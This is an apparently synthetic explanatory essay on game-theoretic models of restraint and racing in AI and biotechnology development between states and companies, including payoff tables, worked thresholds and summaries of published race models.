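# Why restraint on AI and biotechnology depends on the differing priorities of states and companies

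## The argument and the concepts it needs

Restraint means that a government, company or scientist who could develop or use a technology decides to delay it, limit it or leave it alone. The issue comes up often in artificial intelligence and biotechnology, where the same work can bring large benefits and serious harm. Restraint is unilateral when an actor holds back whatever others do, and coordinated when several actors hold back together, each on condition that the others do too.

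Many people who write about technology policy doubt that coordinated restraint can last. A common argument for that doubt has two premises and a conclusion:

- Actors gain and lose unequally from a technology. They therefore have different priorities: they give different weight to profit, security, prestige and safety when these aims conflict.
- Each actor's choice changes what the others can afford to do.
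- So coordinated restraint is hard to achieve.

Actors with different priorities affect one another, so a cautious one that stops alone may lose by it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that a state which slows its own AI development risks falling behind its rivals, and concludes that lasting restraint of almost any kind requires states to check on each other. A company can also affect a foreign military. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts treated the private firm's success as an extension of American state power.

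Restraint can be hard without being impossible. If the argument is right, failure should be common, and success should take unusual effort or circumstances. Some writers go further. Leicht, for example, argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that national interests, political incentives and bad timing make meaningful international rules agreed in advance "nearly impossible". A handful of successes would be much stronger evidence against that claim than against the argument here.

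### Kinds of restraint

An actor can delay a technology, for example by putting off a product launch until safety tests are complete. It can also limit how the technology is used. British law on in vitro fertilisation, for example, let scientists experiment on human embryos under licence, but only up to fourteen days after fertilisation. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, discusses this rule as a precedent for AI. Finally, an actor can ban an activity outright. Barnett describes an international ban on training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power, which would still let people use existing models.

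Quiet abandonment, in which an actor drops a project without announcing it, is harder to see. Many industrialised countries ran nuclear power demonstration projects during the 1960s, and many of these came to nothing, according to *A theory of international technology regulation* by the political scientist Rabitz (2025). Outsiders cannot easily tell whether caution or poor economics ended such a project, and rivals get little reassurance from the abandonment because nobody has promised anything.

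Barnett doubts that milder kinds of restraint would be much easier to agree on for AI. A government that wants to be confident it has slowed or steered development must be able to monitor the training of models, which requires largely the same equipment and inspectors as halting development would. Rules that rest on legal liability or on companies' own reports need less equipment and fewer inspectors, but they also give less assurance of success.

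Patell and Guest use "restraint" more narrowly, to mean a promise by the United States not to threaten other countries' survival with powerful AI, even if it comes to have such AI. In the terms used here, such a promise is a limit on use.

### What states, companies and researchers want

States typically want security, economic growth, standing and protection for their citizens. Chesterman observes that most states outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. Poorer states often also worry that they will miss the benefits altogether. A United Nations advisory body found that seven wealthy countries belonged to all the prominent international efforts to govern AI that it reviewed, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none.

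Biotechnology divides states along similar lines. A handful of industrialised countries and China do most of the research in synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things. In talks on the subject, states with little capacity have pressed for access to the technology, a share of the benefits, or protection against risks that cross borders. Rabitz reports that the United States has shunned international rules that would weaken its companies' intellectual property or impose onerous risk assessments.

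A company needs revenue and investors, whatever else its founders care about. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that would serve humanity without needing to generate a financial return. Just over three years later, as Simon Chesterman recalls in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, it adopted a "capped-profit" structure so that it could spend more on computing power and staff. In biotechnology, established pharmaceutical and agricultural firms have mainly been interested in the parts of synthetic biology that overlap with their existing work, such as gene editing. Rabitz therefore finds no united industry lobby for the whole field. Companies sometimes don't push a technology forward because they see no market in it yet.

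Researchers want to make discoveries, get credit for them and have the means to work. In AI, those means have shifted towards industry. According to figures Chesterman cites, about a fifth of new AI PhDs in the United States went into industry two decades ago, compared with around seventy percent by the early 2020s. This change reflects where the money and computers are, and only indirectly what the researchers would prefer. AI also has no single clear purpose, whereas the scientists who developed in vitro fertilisation wanted to help infertile couples have children. Chesterman thinks the clarity of that goal made it easier to debate the research and set limits on it.

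### Payoffs and two dilemmas

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, makes the argument more exact. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one actor. Officials rank outcomes similarly, but without numbers. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a line, would be much worse off if only Russia built one, and would only have wasted money if both did. The memorandum left out the possibility that neither would build, and Jervis points out that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

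In the tables below, actors A and B each decide whether to hold back or to race. A's payoff comes first in each cell and B's second. The numbers are only illustrations.

*Prisoner's dilemma*

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Mutual racing is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither actor would gain by changing its choice alone.

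The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S. T is the "temptation" payoff for racing alone, R the "reward" for mutual restraint, P the "punishment" for mutual racing, and S the "sucker" payoff for holding back alone. Only the order of the payoffs matters. A and B have identical priorities in this game and still fail to achieve mutual restraint, so the second premise can explain a failure of restraint without the first.

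Now raise R from 3 to 5 and change nothing else.

*Trust dilemma*

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, and both actors prefer it to any other outcome. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because an actor that stops alone lowers its payoff from 2 to 1. Game theorists also call this game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each leave to chase a hare.

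*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls the two motives for racing "greed" and "fear". A side has the greed motive if it prefers racing alone to mutual restraint (T > R), and the fear motive if it prefers mutual racing to being the only one to hold back (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, while the trust dilemma has only fear. The distinction matters for policy because reassurance can remove fear but not greed.

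Whether A should hold back depends on p, the probability that B will. Holding back is worth 5p + 1(1 − p) to A, and racing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), so A should hold back if p is above one half. In general, the threshold is (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]. If mutual restraint were worth 8 instead of 5, the threshold would fall to one-fifth. If mutual restraint were still worth 5 but holding back alone were worth −3 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to five-sixths.

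Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited, the outcome with payoff S, did most to drive states apart. The American dispute over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb centred on this fear. Opponents believed the United States had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters said that if the Soviets built the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two sides assigned very different values to S, even though they were considering the same rival.

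Changing these numbers can make cooperation more or less likely, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies this idea to companies. For instance, if customers pay less for unsafe products, a firm gains less by neglecting safety while its competitors are careful.

Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, is a trust dilemma. They think such a race would risk war, loss of control over the AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home, so the United States and China would each rather stop if the other did. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could favour a moratorium. The case depends on governments believing in the dangers,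 and even a government that does may still race because it fears its rival will. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, a US government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and it goes ahead.

Actors may also have different payoffs, and this is where unequal priorities do the most damage. If A has the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma and B has those from the trust dilemma, A races whatever B does. B would stop if A did, but B knows A's priorities and so expects A to race. That leaves B with a payoff of 1 for stopping or 2 for racing, so B races too. One actor with a motive to race is enough to prevent mutual restraint, even when both would have preferred it to the race, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out for unequal players in general.

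Some actors may not want mutual restraint. In the game that human players faced in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player receives a payoff of 2 in a single round if both develop unsafely and only 1 if both are careful, a pattern game theorists call Deadlock. Mutual care is better only over the whole race, and only when the accumulated risk from unsafe play can exceed about 13 percent. An actor that thinks the risk is below such a threshold has no reason to negotiate restraint.

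*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of relations between states, and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements when no authority stands above them. These simple games leave out repetition, among other things. Rivals who expect to meet again can punish a cheat later, which can make cooperation an equilibrium even with prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Repetition helps less when one side expects a single win to settle the contest.

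### Two published versions

Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, wrote the essay for Just Security while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. He names three obstacles to governing AI. First, power has moved from public to private hands, in basic research as well as in products. Second, most states hesitate to regulate because they fear pushing innovation abroad. Third, international bodies handle shared problems badly, as climate change has shown, and many of them resist giving companies a role even though companies now do most AI work. Chesterman concludes that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa.

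This applies the unequal-stakes premise to particular actors, and it explains well why good intentions have produced so little. It is less convincing as a claim about what states can do. According to the essay itself, China broke up or cut down its large technology companies between 2020 and 2023 and accepted trillions of dollars in lost share value, so a government that cares enough can evidently restrain its own firms. Restraint between governments looks harder to achieve. Chatham House says that competition between the United States and China has brought talks on global AI governance to a standstill, and that the European Union is retreating too, partly because it fears an American backlash.

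Rabitz is more concerned with timing. While a technology is new, nobody knows its risks, technical limits or commercial value, and a few countries own most of the capacity to use it. Those countries expect to gain from the technology while others expect to lose, so they want different rules. The uncertainty and disagreement ease as knowledge grows and the technology spreads, but by then "lock-in" has made it hard to change course. Companies defend their profits, and public institutions, infrastructure, habits and existing rules have all developed around the technology. Even the weak guidelines that states adopted early on become hard to change.

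Rabitz uses synthetic biology as the example of a young technology and nuclear power as the example of an old one. On synthetic biology, states have produced little beyond non-binding guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes and a series of non-binding decisions under the biodiversity treaty. On nuclear power, governments adopted several binding conventions after the Chernobyl reactor disaster in 1986, but these mostly turned existing voluntary standards into law and left monitoring weak. Rabitz infers that states would have written better rules without lock-in. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened without lock-in, and governments may have had other reasons to refuse foreign inspectors. Rabitz also says that failure is not certain, since states can sometimes trade concessions on unrelated matters.

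AI fits the theory awkwardly because once AI chips are widespread, states might agree more readily on a limit but be unable to enforce it. Rabitz argues that the spread of a technology brings states' interests closer together and makes agreement easier. Barnett sees the same spread as a threat, because a limit is comparatively easy to police while a few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips and a few large data centres hold most of them.

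### What would count against the argument

A run of cases in which actors with clearly divergent priorities held back together would weaken the claim that restraint is hard, though no single treaty or collapse would settle the matter. Historical agreements between unequal parties are the place to look for such cases, but it matters what the reluctant party got in return. Chesterman describes the bargain behind the International Atomic Energy Agency as one in which states would share the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology in exchange for a commitment not to build weapons. Such a bargain changes the parties' incentives, and if the argument is right, we should expect states to need one. Restraint that held without any such inducement would be harder to reconcile with the argument.

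If observers infer an actor's priorities from its refusal to stop, every failure of restraint will seem to confirm the argument. They need evidence of those priorities that predates the outcome, such as budgets, internal papers or negotiating positions.

If restraint failed among actors who all preferred mutual restraint, that would also count against the argument, or at least against its explanation of why restraint fails. Jervis gives reasons to expect some such failures. Leaders cannot bind their successors, and one state's precautions can look like preparations for attack. Katzke and Futerman cite another reason from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance can also expose secrets an enemy could use. Where that is the obstacle, a safer method of inspection might produce an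 agreement, but bringing the parties' priorities closer together would not.

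## Why the leader and the follower need different reasons to stop

The payoff tables above put A and B in the same position. In a real race one of them is usually ahead, and that changes what each could gain by hurrying. A leader may win without taking risks, while a follower will probably lose unless it takes some.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later work on AI races builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at between 0 and 1, depending on the "enmity"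 between the teams.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 60 percent.

A race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if two teams have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1 and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, the risk of disaster is 50 percent when neither knows its own capability or the other's, and 67 percent when both capabilities are public. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 percent. The risk rises because a team that can see a rival close behind cuts its safety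 sharply. This complicates arms control because an inspector who confirms that a rival has stopped may also learn how close that rival is.

In this model, disaster is never worse than the worst defeat, because both are worth 0 at full enmity. The model therefore doesn't fit a state that fears extinction more than subordination.

### The two-state model

Roussel and colleagues removed that limit. Their model has two states, a leader and a follower, and each chooses once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. Five quantities decide what they do:

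- Δ, the capability gap, is the leader's advantage in such things as computing power, research progress and wealth. At zero the two are level.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
- C is the cost of losing control of the AI. A disaster is worth −C to both states, whoever causes it.
- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is small, even a slight lead almost guarantees victory.
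- s is the safety level. A state that pauses has s = 1. A state that races has s = 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15 percent chance of disaster.

When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e ≈ 2.72, and the follower wins with probability 1 − P. The constant B = (1 − s)/σ measures the value of the speed a state gains by racing while the other pauses. If only the leader races, its chance of winning rises to P / [P + (1 − P)e^(−B)]. If only the follower races, the leader's chance falls to P / [P + (1 − P)e^B].

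Each state compares its expected payoff from pausing with its expected payoff from racing. Suppose the follower pauses. A leader that also pauses can expect P + (1 − P)(1 − W), with no risk of disaster. A leader that races wins more often, but each win is now worth only s − (1 − s)C on average. Setting the two payoffs equal and solving for C gives the point at which the leader switches, and the same method gives three more thresholds. A state pauses when C is at least:

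- for the leader, if the follower pauses: [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1
- for the leader, if the follower races: [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1
- for the follower, if the leader pauses: [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1
- for the follower, if the leader races: [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P − 1

Each state's formulas include its own chance of losing, which is 1 − P for the leader and P for the follower. The more likely a state is to lose a race on equal terms, the more it must fear disaster before it will hold back.

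Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause with little persuasion. Trust is the trust dilemma described in the previous section. In Preemption, the only equilibrium is for both states to race, and the prisoner's dilemma is a special case. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. The simpler tables could not show Subversion because they assumed two identical states, so neither could be the leader.

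### A worked example

The thresholds below are illustrative and use s = 0.85 and σ = 0.2 in these formulas, so B = 0.75. When W = 1, a safe win is worth 1, a defeat 0 and a disaster −C. For a state with C = 1, disaster is as far below defeat as defeat is below a safe win.

| Lead (Δ) and winner's advantage (W) | Leader pauses if follower does | Leader pauses regardless | Follower pauses if leader does | Follower pauses regardless |
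|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0, W = 1 | 0.76 | 2.16 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Δ = 0.2, W = 1 | any C | 0.70 | 1.57 | 3.63 |
| Δ = 0.2, W = 0.7 | any C | 0.19 | 0.80 | 2.24 |

Two level states race if C is below 0.76 and pause if it is above 2.16. In between they face a trust dilemma.

A lead of 0.2 gives the leader a 73 percent chance of winning on equal terms. Suppose W and C are both 1. The leader would then rather pause alone than have both states race. Pausing alone lowers its chance of winning to 56 percent, but it also cuts the risk of disaster from 15 percent to under 7 percent, because only a win by the follower is still dangerous.

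If the leader pauses, the follower has a 27 percent chance of winning if it also pauses and a 44 percent chance if it races. Even after allowing for disaster, racing is worth 0.31 to the follower and pausing 0.27, so it races. The leader's pause removes the follower's fear of being left behind but strengthens the temptation to overtake. The follower pauses too only when C exceeds 1.57.

Reassurance is therefore of limited use once one side is well ahead. With these values of s and σ, and with both states equally afraid of disaster, a trust dilemma can arise only while the lead is below about 0.12, whatever W is. With a larger lead, the leader would be willing to pause at levels of C where the follower would still race.

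Reducing the winner's advantage, W, does more to persuade the follower to pause. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the follower's threshold for joining a pause falls from 1.57 to 0.80, and at C = 1 both states stop. The leader could reduce W by sharing the benefits of the technology or by making a believable promise not to use it against the loser, such as the one Patell and Guest want from the United States. The follower has to believe the promise before anyone knows who will win.

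Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty, which they call σ, favours restraint. In the level race, halving σ to 0.1 raises the two thresholds from 0.76 and 2.16 to 1.59 and 8.86. They describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in practice it measures how far luck can overcome a lead. Their formula fits that description poorly because the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always succeeds.

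### When only one state is worried

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and leave differing beliefs to future work. Their formulas still show what would happen if beliefs differed, because each threshold depends on only one state's fear of disaster. The figures below are again illustrative and keep W at 1.

In a level race where A has a C of 2 and B has a C of 0.5, B races whatever A does. A would pause alongside an equally worried rival, but its C is just below the 2.16 needed to pause alone, so both race. If A's C were 3, it would pause alone. Its chance of winning would then fall from 50 to 32 percent, while the risk of disaster would fall only from 15 to 10 percent.

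When one state leads by 0.2, mutual restraint depends on which state is less concerned. If the leader's C is 2 and the follower's is 0.5, the leader pauses and the follower races. If the two values are swapped, mutual restraint becomes possible because each state will pause if the other does. The same total worry therefore favors restraint more when the follower has most of it.

Worry can also push a state towards racing. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states would run the same risk if they raced, but a government may trust its own engineers more than its rival's. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the gain from building AGI first, rather than coming second, is

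π_self × V − I + D × (π_self − π_rival),

where V is the value of the prize, I the cost of investment and D the damage from a disaster. The two π terms are the probabilities, as the state sees them, that its own AI and its rival's would be safe. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all human mental work.) Say V is 10, I is 2 and D is 50, and the state puts its own chance of success at 90 percent and its rival's at 80 percent. The prize less the investment is worth 7, and the chance to keep a less careful rival from winning adds 5. If D doubles to 100, the second figure doubles to 10.

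A state with these beliefs will treat warnings about catastrophe as a reason to keep going, and two such states can each race to protect the world from the other. Evidence that neither side knows how to control the technology would do more to persuade them to stop, because it closes the gap between π_self and π_rival.

### Whether racing is always the better choice

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that acceleration is the better choice whatever rivals do. If rivals hold back, an actor that accelerates may capture the whole market or gain a decisive strategic advantage. If they accelerate, an actor that doesn't will become obsolete. Universal acceleration is then the only equilibrium, even though everyone would prefer universal restraint.

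The second half of this argument is more convincing than the first. Dasdan says everyone would prefer restraint because a race outpaces safety work so badly that even winning has a negative expected value. But then an actor whose rivals have all stopped should want to stop too. This contradicts the claim that accelerating is always the better choice, unless actors ignore the danger or expect it to vanish once their rivals hold back. Dasdan concedes that the case for restraint is weaker if actors discount the catastrophic risk, and then relies on wasted investment and bidding wars for staff as the harms they would all prefer to avoid.

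In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the policy research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that either game is possible. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x, less than one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c because of the extra danger.

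Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than the shared cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham, Kavner and Moon call a coordination game, which has the same structure as a trust dilemma. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, accelerating alone is worth 1.6, so a shared cost of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 2 produces a trust dilemma.

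In this model, a country should always accelerate if its rival does, because the rival has already imposed the whole cost c on both of them and holding back would not reduce it. Roussel and colleagues reach a different answer because they tie the risk to whoever wins, so a leader that pauses makes disaster less likely. Much of the case for unilateral restraint depends on which assumption is right. A careful leader can reduce the danger by staying ahead only if the danger comes from the winner's system.

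Abraham and colleagues also model the race over many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives and ends it. Until then, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI, which matter more when AGI is unlikely in any one round. In the example with a shared cost of 1 and a 10 percent chance of AGI each round, steady development is stable if it earns at least 0.07 more per round than accelerating alone. It is not obvious why steady development would earn more. If the faster country also earns more from ordinary AI, these returns make restraint harder. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

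Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go further and argue that racing is generally in nobody's interest. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, mutual racing 2, racing alone 4 and holding back alone 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1, since a race would raise the risks of war, misuse and loss of control and leave less time for safety research. They also lower racing alone to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Its lead might be too small, and rivals could steal the AI model or sabotage the data centres. In 2025 AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 requires keeping out the best-resourced state attackers.

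These changes make mutual restraint an equilibrium, but only just. A state whose rival holds back gets 3 either way, and a state whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, and a slightly lower value for racing alone would fix the problem by making restraint the better choice when the rival holds back. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, but they argue that no rival is certain to and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too.

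Katzke and Futerman argue against racing by using the assumptions of those who favor it. Superintelligence is worth racing for only if it gives the first state that builds it a decisive military advantage. That requires a very fast leap in capability, because a slow improvement would give others time to catch up or interfere. But a fast leap is also when control is hardest, so the danger rises with the prize. Roussel and colleagues' formulas leave out this link because they treat the prize, W, and the risk of disaster as independent.

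A state also could not easily race without provoking an attack. According to Katzke and Futerman, it could do so only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence means, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals believed they could still win. The first condition contradicts the assumption that states are well informed, and the size of the project makes secrecy unlikely. If rivals believe they can still win, the race is close, and the state cannot count on winning it.

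Their example of a trust dilemma gives each state 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the better choice in every case, but their text makes the intended order clear.) By the threshold formula in the previous section, a state should hold back if it believes the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine. Inspections could miss many violations and still provide that much confidence. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint is worth five times as much as racing alone in the example, and a follower facing complete defeat might value the two differently.

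In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) restate the case against racing and add that China does not yet appear determined to race. They point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which is ahead and could go to war with each expecting to win. Roussel and colleagues, however, suspect that doubt about the size of the gap would help a moratorium. Both could be right, since doubt might discourage a state from trying to win the race and still make it misjudge a crisis.

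These arguments are strongest for a leader that believes in the danger, because it can often slow down to reduce the risk and still expect to win. They are weaker for a follower that expects to lose everything if it is defeated. Dasdan's conclusion holds best for states that hardly believe in the danger.

### Testing the assumptions

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a "pause" is closer to careful development than to a halt. When both states pause, one still wins safely. This suits the leader, which keeps its 73 percent chance of winning in the example above.

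*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, calculates when a joint pause is stable, assuming that the pause means nobody builds superintelligence. It measures the value of winning and the harm of disaster relative to that outcome. The pause is stable if the probability of disaster is higher than the value of winning divided by the sum of the two. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The size of the lead does not affect the threshold, because a state that builds while the other does nothing is sure to come first.

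A full halt also changes which state is reluctant. In the earlier race, with a lead of 0.2 and W = 1, suppose both states value a world without superintelligence at 0.5, midway between victory and defeat. Each would keep to a halt if C is above 2.33. The leader prefers a halt to an open race only if C is above 0.81, because it expects to win the race, while the follower prefers a halt at any C. If a pause preserves the lead, however, the follower is the state that needs persuading. Negotiators therefore need to know which kind of restraint is being proposed.

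The 15 percent risk is an assumption, though not an arbitrary one. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 percent. They also cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. Their formulas also use 0.15 for the speed a state gains by racing. If the speed gain stays at 0.15 but the risk is only 5 percent, the threshold for mutual restraint between level states rises from 0.76 to 4.28. A state that sees no risk will race no matter how bad it thinks a disaster would be.

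Roussel and colleagues believe that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in Britain, and the safety institutes that several governments have set up since. This is good evidence that governments take the danger more seriously than they did. It doesn't show that they fear it more than losing the race, because a government can fund a safety institute and still race.

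More players would probably make restraint harder. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams raise the danger in most cases. But they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. Roussel and colleagues expect a third serious contender to narrow the conditions in which a moratorium is stable.

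The assumption of a single move is harder to judge. Given more time, a state might pause while each extra month of safety work is worth more than the advantage of moving first, and then race. The threat of later punishment does little to deter a state if the first superintelligence settles the contest. But it may not, since the loser could still build its own system, and then a careful winner would no longer guarantee safety.

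States also contain competing interests. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidential elections, held every four years, give the governing party reasons to favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest. A government might accept that losing control of AI would be far worse than losing a race, yet do little to prevent it if it expects the disaster to come after the next election and the blame for falling behind to come before.

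## When two competing companies can slow down together

Most of the models above let each side choose its pace once. Companies can change theirs at any time, so one could slow down, watch its rival, and speed up again if the rival keeps going. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when this ability to respond is enough to make two profit-seeking firms hold back without government help. They wrote after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and other AI company leaders had called for "pacing", or slowing development of the most capable AI systems enough for safety work to keep up. Employees of these companies had already warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone.

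### How the model works

In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A firm at speed 1 is racing, and its capability grows by one unit per unit of time. A firm at speed 0 is pausing, and its capability stays the same. Safety, meaning the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle without danger, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. If a firm keeps racing, its capability will eventually exceed safety. A firm that starts level with safety will stay level with it by developing at speed g, which is called pacing.

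Only the more advanced firm affects the risk. While its capability is at or below the safety level, no disaster can happen. Once its capability exceeds that level, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the rate at which disasters strike, can rise as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety. At a hazard of 0.75, the chance of a disaster within one unit of time is about 53 percent. A pause does not remove the hazard immediately, because systems that are already too advanced stay dangerous until safety catches up.

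A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability A′, earns a profit of e^(αA − βA′) at that moment, where α is larger than β. The firm's own progress therefore raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. When both race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β, so slowing down reduces growth even if the firms stay level. Firms discount future profit at rate r, which must be larger than α − β because endless racing without a disaster would otherwise have infinite value.

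### How much risk makes pacing last

Suppose both firms are level with safety. If they pace together forever, their profits grow at g(α − β) with no risk, so each unit of current profit is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)]. If they race forever at a constant hazard λ, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β but could end at any time, so each unit is worth 1/[r − (α − β) + λ]. Pacing is worth more whenever λ is above (1 − g)(α − β), the growth the firms give up by pacing.

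That is the lower of two cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's first theorem, which covers plans in which each firm's speed depends only on the two capabilities and the safety level at that moment. A pair of such plans must be an equilibrium from every position in the race, not just from the start. When the hazard rises with distance from safety, λ is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

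Below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot keep pacing permanently. A firm that races gets at least the value of a joint race, because its rival can go no faster than it does. If that value is higher than the value of pacing, either firm would race instead.

The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, comes from the case of a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races. Suppose this leader is level with safety and slows from speed 1 to speed g. Its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α, but it avoids the hazard for as long as it stays in front. The rate β doesn't matter, because the rival races either way. Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down even though its rival won't, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, racing is the best reply to a rival that always races, but both firms would prefer to pace together, much as in the trust dilemma.

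The table shows an example with a constant hazard, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0.

| Hazard | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | Racing only |
| 0.75 | 0.400 | 0.364 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.4, the firms race even though racing forever would make disaster certain, because they care only about the average outcome. Profits in a joint race grow at a rate of 1, and the risk of losing everything subtracts 0.4, leaving 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 from pacing. As the race continues, the average depends on fewer and fewer cases in which the firms survive and grow very rich. A company that put more weight on survival would start pacing at a lower hazard.

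Competition hinders pacing when a firm gains a lot from its own progress, and much less when it only loses ground to its rival's. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, so that each firm suffers more from the other's progress, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while the upper one stays at 1.0, because mutual racing is less rewarding and firms give up less by pacing. A rise in α, a firm's gain from its own progress, instead raises both cutoffs.

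### Why the leader has to trust the follower

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. The leader gives up its lead by waiting, and then both firms advance only as fast as safety does. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a joint pause preserves the lead, which makes the pause easier for the leader to accept.

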